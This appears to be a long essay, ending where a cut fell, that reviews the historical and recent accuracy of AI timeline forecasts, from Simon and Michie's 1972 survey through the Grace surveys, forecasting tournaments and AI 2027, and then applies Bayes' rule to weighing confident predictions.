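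The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. One of its eight columns for how people had reached their predictions was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. That column had 62 entries, exactly the number of "experts" in the paper, and Sotala agreed that the column must have been mistaken for a list of experts.

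So an AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others were in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but that was enough to make the result unreliable. The study therefore leaves open whether experts and non-experts make different predictions.

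Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. One of the four groups was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work specifically on AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
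| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data behind these differences "incredibly sparse". The smallest groups that fit the percentages have 13, 22, 15 and 8 people. At those sizes, the 13% of "others" is one person, and one more answer of 20 years would have made it 25%. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers would be 7 of 13 against 6 of 22. If the two groups held the same views, chance alone would put the AGI researchers at least that far ahead about one time in nine.

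AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which contains 65 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six others.

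AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, except for the very earliest. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only (1/2)⁶ = 1.6% of the time. So the earliest public predictions probably were unusually optimistic, as people often say.

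### Simon, Minsky and Good

Most accounts of AI's early overconfidence quote the same few people. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers did both, but about 30 years after his deadline. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a program first proved a well-known open conjecture at about the same time.

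In 1960, Simon made his most famous prediction, that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". (*Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985.) Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original passage. In it, Simon added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough environments, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

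This is only a partial defence, because comparative advantage determines who does which job even when one side is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, since the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Simon could therefore expect people to keep many jobs even if machines could do all of them. His technical claim was that machines would be able to do any work, and it was wrong.

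Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more careful in 1961, saying that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which was too early even if a generation is 40 years.

The worst prediction linked to Minsky may not have been his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quote made up. Darrach, who wrote the article, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could explore the moon for months, although the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser found other researchers who said that Darrach had invented quotes. The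 quote should probably not count towards anyone's record, though people still cite it as evidence of overconfidence.

Jack Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, put numbers on his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he expected machines to take over scientific research in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years his expected date moved 16 years later, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

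### What 63 computer scientists thought in 1972

Donald Michie, who ran an AI department in Edinburgh, asked British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the adult human level, and published the results in 1973. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, 63 of the 67 people surveyed answered this question.

| Answer in 1972 | Number of people | Result by December 2026 |
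|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | |
| 10 years | 1 | Wrong |
| 20 years | 16 | Wrong |
| 50 years | 20 | Deadline passed in 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | Right |

Of the 63, 46 (73%) thought that human-level AI was about 50 years away or more. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not turned out wrong after four decades. The 50-year date has since passed too, but ChatGPT came out that year, which makes those answers look much less foolish than Simon's.

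The 26 people who answered "more than 50 years" were right. They were the largest group in the survey, at 41% of respondents, so not every expert prediction from the period failed. Their answer was easier to get right than a specific date, since it covers every later year and the possibility that AI never arrives.

The survey has some weaknesses. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and Michie didn't ask how confident people were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the 1973 article gives almost no detail about how the poll worked. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, adds some background from archives. Michie had first handed out the same questions in June 1972 at a small conference in Italy on the social effects of intelligent machines. British AI researchers were then expecting a government-backed report by the mathematician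 James Lighthill, who wanted to move money away from work like Michie's. The coming report may have made some of them more cautious about promising quick results, but nobody can tell from the answers.

Even so, answers from 63 people are far better evidence of what the field believed than a few famous quotes. The MIRI collection had only 11 other predictions from before 1980, and it counted some large surveys as single entries, which would give Michie's 63 answers no more weight than one of Good's guesses.

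### Was the field always too optimistic?

Muehlhauser examined whether AI researchers have repeatedly overpromised, which would be a reason to discount what they say today. He concluded that they did so mainly between 1956 and 1973. After that, researchers widely knew that the early predictions had failed, and few publicly said they expected human-level AI within the next few decades. The MIRI collection has only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power to the point where computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power.

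Histories of AI often describe a second wave of hype in the early 1980s. It was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them helped the computer company DEC configure customers' orders and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. Investors expected too much of these programs, but few people claimed they would lead to human-level AI. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the excitement, to warn one another what would happen if they promised too much.

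Some well-informed people had also doubted the early optimists. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 conference that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He also warned that technology forecasts are often too conservative, because people assume linear progress when it is exponential. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky offered several bets on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no computer expert, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

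The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed early critique in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak but came to think it was largely correct about the methods of the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) include it among five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser lists them among those who think Dreyfus was right on many points.

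Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than 15 hours reading about AI in the 1960s, mostly guided by optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, and hindsight makes it easy to pick the right sceptics to read. But anyone who looked could have found doubts, and overconfidence was a problem of particular people in a particular period. Most AI researchers in 1972 predicted 50 years or more, so "AI researchers always say 20 years" is a poor summary of the field's record.

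### Who makes predictions and who hears about them

Most published predictions come from people who have chosen to work on AI and to speak about it, and both choices probably skew the predictions towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains the effect of choosing to work on AI. Someone who expects AI to succeed soon is more likely to work on it than someone who expects it to take a century. The same goes for choosing AGI over other kinds of AI research. Experts would therefore be more optimistic than equally knowledgeable people chosen at random.

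Selection bias could explain the 18-year gap between the median predictions of AGI researchers and AI researchers, but the gap could also exist because AGI researchers know more about their subject. AI Impacts treats the gap as roughly the upper limit of the bias, so selection might account for between zero and about two decades.

Publication also biases the record toward short timelines. A book that predicts human-level AI in ten years will attract more readers than one that predicts it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write about life in 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so researchers will record only their predictions.

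A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. In Michie's survey, 17 people said 20 years or less and 46 said 50 years or more. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second had published their views, there would be about nine early predictions and five late ones. A reader would conclude that almost two thirds of computer scientists expected AI within 20 years, when the true share was 27%.

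The people who collect predictions can also skew the record. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original MIRI collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s (18), and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, so the collection may reflect whom its compilers knew more than the views of AI experts in general.

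To measure the publication bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The difference was less than a decade overall. Surveys have selection problems too. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* notes that at least two recruited people at AGI conferences, and another asked acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast.

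Selective memory probably also affects how accurate past forecasts appear, though nobody seems to have measured this. People remember Simon's 20-year forecast because it was bold and wrong, but hardly anyone quotes the 26 computer scientists who correctly predicted more than 50 years.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

According to a popular theory, people predict exciting technologies for just before the end of their own lives, so that they will live to benefit. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this theory to Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine. If it were true, age would have a strong negative correlation with the predicted wait. A 30-year-old would tend to predict AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old in about ten.

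AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier tested the idea differently, by estimating when each of 55 predictors would die. Only 12 of the predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death. Both tests used versions of the same small collection of predictions, and neither gives any real support to the theory, so a forecaster's age is not a good reason to dismiss a predicted date.

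### The base rate for early dates

The success rate of AI timeline claims depends on the kind of claim. Public claims made before the end of 2001 that human-level AI would arrive within 25 years have all failed. In Michie's survey, where people could also say that AI would take a long time, 41% of the answers were right. Claims that AI would not arrive by a date that has now passed have all been right.

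Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures and no successes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 15 predictions had been independent tests, we could be 95% confident that such predictions come true less than 18% of the time. But they all failed because AI did not exist by 2012. Similarly, if 15 people predict different opening dates for the same bridge and it is still unfinished after the last date, all 15 are wrong. That is a reason to doubt how they chose their dates, but it is little evidence about whether the bridge will open next year.

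The early failures justify some distrust of confidence and reputation. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, yet their public predictions, made without much hedging, were wrong by decades. The lesson applies best to similar claims today, which set short deadlines for very broad abilities and rest mainly on the speaker's authority. It applies less to a narrow milestone with a clear test. Simon's chess prediction was of this kind and still took four times as long to come true as he expected, but one example can't establish a rate.

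Adding years to a forecast is an unreliable way to correct for the biases. AI Impacts roughly estimates the bias at less than a decade for public statements and about two decades for groups that attract optimists. Applied in full, these corrections could move a prediction of 2035 to almost any date up to 2065. The estimates also come from comparing groups' predictions with one another, because there was no arrival date to check them against. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the median prediction from AGI researchers in the collection will have been exactly right, the median from AI researchers will have been 18 years too late, and correcting for optimism will have made either forecast worse.

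## Have recent AI forecasts been too early or too late?

Recent AI forecasts have been too early for some tasks and too late for others. Since 2022, most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low, and forecasts about mathematical research have been decades too late. But several famous predictions that AI would replace drivers or outperform radiologists by a certain date were too early. Nobody can check forecasts of human-level AI yet, though the date surveyed researchers give for it has moved 19 years earlier since 2016.

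### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The forecast for each milestone was the year by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of achieving it.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared these forecasts with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. He counted six milestones that AI reached early and six that were late. AI reached the poker and history essay milestones in exactly the predicted years. The dates he lists show eight late milestones, including five that AI had not yet reached, but the split is still fairly even.

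The year of grading affected the score, though. The researchers had predicted 2026 for 15 of the milestones, so in 2023 those could be early or undecided but not late. All six early milestones came from this group, and most involved language or code. The eight late ones all had predicted dates of 2022 or before, and included three milestones for video games and one for laundry.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers. This time Alexander found that AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers predicted and none later. That count means little, because their earliest predicted date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. A more serious problem is that AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began. For example, it beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about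 three months after the survey closed and reached five more, which the researchers had put four to ten years away. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a delay that sounds right for the difficulty, whatever year it is. The two surveys were six years apart, so if people did only that, every date would have moved six years later. The median date moved three years, halfway between that and no change.

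The biggest miss was in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037, but AI did it by 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, did no better than the AI researchers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and answered shorter-term questions that would show who was accurate. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

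| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are closely related, because better language models raise all four scores. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about how fast language models would improve, and that the superforecasters' mistake was worse. Treating the outcomes as unrelated would overstate their error, since the chance of all four happening would then be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

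Both the superforecasters and the experts expected far too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions suited that rule because they were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

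AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple base-rate formula. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Those 56 questions could just have been harder than the rest.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A group much more optimistic about AI made more accurate forecasts. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, recruiting them mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to compare the median forecasts with the results.

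| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

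The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, they expected a gain of 27 percentage points, and the actual gain was 47. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny.

The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. The overall median was within a point of the actual score, partly by luck.

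Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, came third out of the 421. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower at forecasting the benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

### How wide were the ranges?

A forecaster can miss by a lot and still be well calibrated if the range around the forecast was wide enough. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tested his readers' calibration by asking them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a 90% confidence interval for each answer, a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten.

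In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that his readers' forecasts were overconfident before any results were known. When asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat, readers gave ranges that overlapped so little that no answer from 0 to 100 lay inside more than half of them. At least half the readers therefore had to be wrong, whatever happened, though anyone could have avoided this by answering "0 to 100". Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both from people who he thought expected far too little of AI and from people who expected AGI soon.

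The AI Digest respondents did much better. They could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about a third of them did. On each of the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained the result. When the two questions about revenue and public concern are included, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the result, close to the intended 80%.

The difference probably arises because AI Digest asked about one year ahead and supplied the current scores, while Carlini asked about two to six years ahead. People who choose to fill in an optional range may also be more careful than most. Even in this group, only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the actual figure, so good calibration on benchmarks didn't extend to revenue.

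### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress.

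Many recent AI forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His predictions were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

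Todd blames two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also thought about scores in terms of points gained instead of doublings. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will forecast far too low.

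In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the companies' leaders.

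Todd is reviewing a period in which events favored his views, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He does count his own misses, the largest of which was in mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

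Forecasters have even been slow to predict AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the panel's median forecasts for when AI would beat the best human forecasters were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. An analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had already drawn level, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament with hundreds of entrants. These results don't show that AI can reliably beat the best human forecasters, but even 2028 now looks a little late.

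### Revenue and jobs

Forecasts of things other than test scores have erred in both directions. AI companies have earned far more than forecasters expected. The AI Digest respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple during the year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

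Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd notes that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Revenue shows that customers want AI, but not that AI can take over whole jobs. Todd and most other forecasters on the panel expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

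Confident claims about particular occupations have done worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions, lists this as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. Hinton's claim was narrower than that label, since he didn't say that hospitals would have no radiologists left. His advice was still bad, because both deadlines have passed and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing.

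Promises about self-driving cars were easier to check. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2021 Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no Tesla had made the trip by then. The technology arrived later and in fewer places than promised. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities.

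Forecasters who saw fast progress on typical cases seem to have underestimated the time needed for rare cases and for the rest of the job. A score of 80% can be a record on a benchmark, but a car that can handle only 80% of journeys still needs a driver. Even a car that needed help only once every 1,000 miles would need it ten times in a year of 10,000 miles, and any of those times could be fatal. Besides reading scans, radiologists examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

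The Ledger's five settled predictions show the same split. The one that came true was the Olympiad gold medal, a test with a clear score. The four misses were Hinton's claim, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and two predictions from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, and the word "may" makes his prediction hard to mark as wrong.

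One success in five is not a reliable measure of how often AI forecasts come true, because the Ledger selects the most prominent public predictions. Amodei's prediction may also have come true late. Todd's rule would extend its deadline to September 2026, and whether it had come true by then depends on whose code is counted.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Its forecasts cover benchmarks, business and human-level AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors have since compared the scenario with actual events.

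They measured how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario. If the scenario has a score rising by 20 points in 12 months and the real rise takes 18 months, the pace is 12 ÷ 18, or 67%. In early 2026, they graded the predictions for 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they preferred to average by category. Most of the descriptive predictions had held up. For example, AI assistants that could order food or book travel appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, as the scenario predicted. The scenario overestimated the leading company's lead over its competitors, predicting three to nine months when the real gap was two months at most.

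By August the pace looked faster, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated it at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario came out about 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the world would reach the scenario's end-of-2027 point in the middle of 2029, and at 70% to 90%, between spring 2028 and spring 2029. So the scenario was too early, but not by much. It was too cautious about revenue, since it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

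The forecasters graded their own work, which calls for some caution. But anyone could check the numbers they had written down, and Todd, who had no part in the scenario, considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

Their dates have moved a lot since then. In August 2026, each of them forecast when a leading company would rather give up its human programmers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that this would happen by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070.

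Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the original scenario. In August they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

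This is a big change to base on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, and 1.3 would have been much less dramatic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. They also tried several simpler methods, some of which gave dates in 2028. Whichever date is right, an event with a probability under 4% in one model happened within three months, so that model's range was too narrow.

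### Current dates for human-level AI

Grace's surveys have included the same two questions about human-level AI since 2016: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do every occupation that well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the first three rounds. Portfolio gives the results of the fourth, which took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026.

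| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for AI that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Respondents changed between surveys, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the conferences added in 2023 held similar views to those from the original two.

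The two columns should nearly agree, since an occupation consists of tasks, but in the latest survey they are 56 years apart. The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues asked about dates. In 2023, people who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance had a combined answer 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for fixed years had one 34 years away. Many researchers probably have no settled view, so 2042 is a rough indication at best. That estimate is also two years old, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

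Newer forecasts mostly predict earlier dates, although they often use an easier test. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He sees only an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already did, 24% expected it to within two years and 19% in three to five years, which puts the median at around 2029. The poll was small, and half the respondents thought AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

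Participants in the 2022 tournament gave much later dates. They were asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the superforecasters' probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts among the participants gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them.

The superforecasters' large errors on benchmarks are a good reason to expect high scores sooner, but a weaker reason to prefer other forecasters' dates over theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates for human-level AI predicted benchmarks about equally well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about how much further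 AI has to go.

In 2023, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both made their forecasts much earlier. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. He changed this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Bengio gave the same range, but as a confidence interval that he expected to contain the true figure.

Counted from 2023, the range of 5 to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, and it could prove too late as well as too early. Lifland and colleagues think there is a fair chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Researchers in the latest Grace survey gave a 50% chance that by 2042 AI will be able to do every task. By that much stricter definition, they see nearly an even chance that AI will arrive after 2043.

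## How much should a confident prediction change your mind?

A confident prediction is evidence only if the speaker was more likely to make it if it will come true than if it won't. Whatever was going to happen, some people would predict human-level AI within five years and others would rule it out for a century. How confident they sound is a poor guide to who is worth listening to.

### Bayes' rule for a claim

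Bayes' rule gives the amount a confident prediction should change your mind. It uses your prior, which is the probability you gave the event before you heard the prediction. It also uses how likely the speaker was to make the prediction if it is true, and how likely if it is false.

Suppose you see a 20% chance that AI will do all office work as well as people within ten years, and a researcher then announces that it will. You think she would say this half the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. In 100 such situations, the claim is true in 20, and she makes it in 10 of those. It is false in the other 80, and she makes it in 24. So she makes the claim 34 times and is right 10 times:

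(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.10 ÷ 0.34 = 29%.

A rise from 20% to 29% is modest for a confident statement from an expert. A faster way to get the same answer is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. Odds of 1 to 4 then become 5 to 12, or 29%.

If a speaker always says "five years", both probabilities are 100%, the ratio is 1 and your 20% stays at 20%. Elon Musk is fairly close to this. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and smarter than everyone within five years. Fortune (2024) noted that his forecasts are often too early, especially for products he is trying to sell, and that he was selling an AI model called Grok. He had planned to fly to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck came out more than two years late. If someone with that record would make such a claim 95% of the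 time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, your 20% becomes 21%. The second part of his forecast could still come true by April 2029, but his prediction gives you little reason to expect it.

A confident prediction of "never" or "not for a century" needs the same test. A critic who has dismissed every AI forecast for 30 years would dismiss the next one whether or not AI was close, so the ratio is again 1. The critic's record doesn't help either, because a prediction that human-level AI won't arrive can't be proven wrong until it does.

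A prediction should change your mind more when it goes against what the speaker usually predicts. Suppose you give a 30% chance to AI taking longer than a century, and an engineer who has spent years predicting it soon now says "not for a century". If she is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, your 30% should rise to 63%. Hinton's move to earlier dates in 2023 also went against his previous predictions, though it could still have been an overreaction.

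Several people making the same claim can be strong evidence, but only if they reached it separately. Three researchers with a ratio of 1.7 each would together take you from 20% to 54%. If all three had relied on the same report, they should take you only to about 29%. When Cerebras announced its "brain-scale" computer in August 2021, Future Timeline's *World's first brain-scale AI solution* (2021) repeated the company's comparison with 100 trillion synapses. Anyone who read both the announcement and the blog still had only one source for the comparison, and that source was a company selling computers.

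### A prior from 70 years of failure

The 20% prior in the example was made up. A less arbitrary prior can be based on how long people have been trying and failing, as Tom Davidson did in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and treated each year since the field began in 1956 as one attempt to build it.

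In its simplest form, his rule puts the chance of success next year, after n failed years, at

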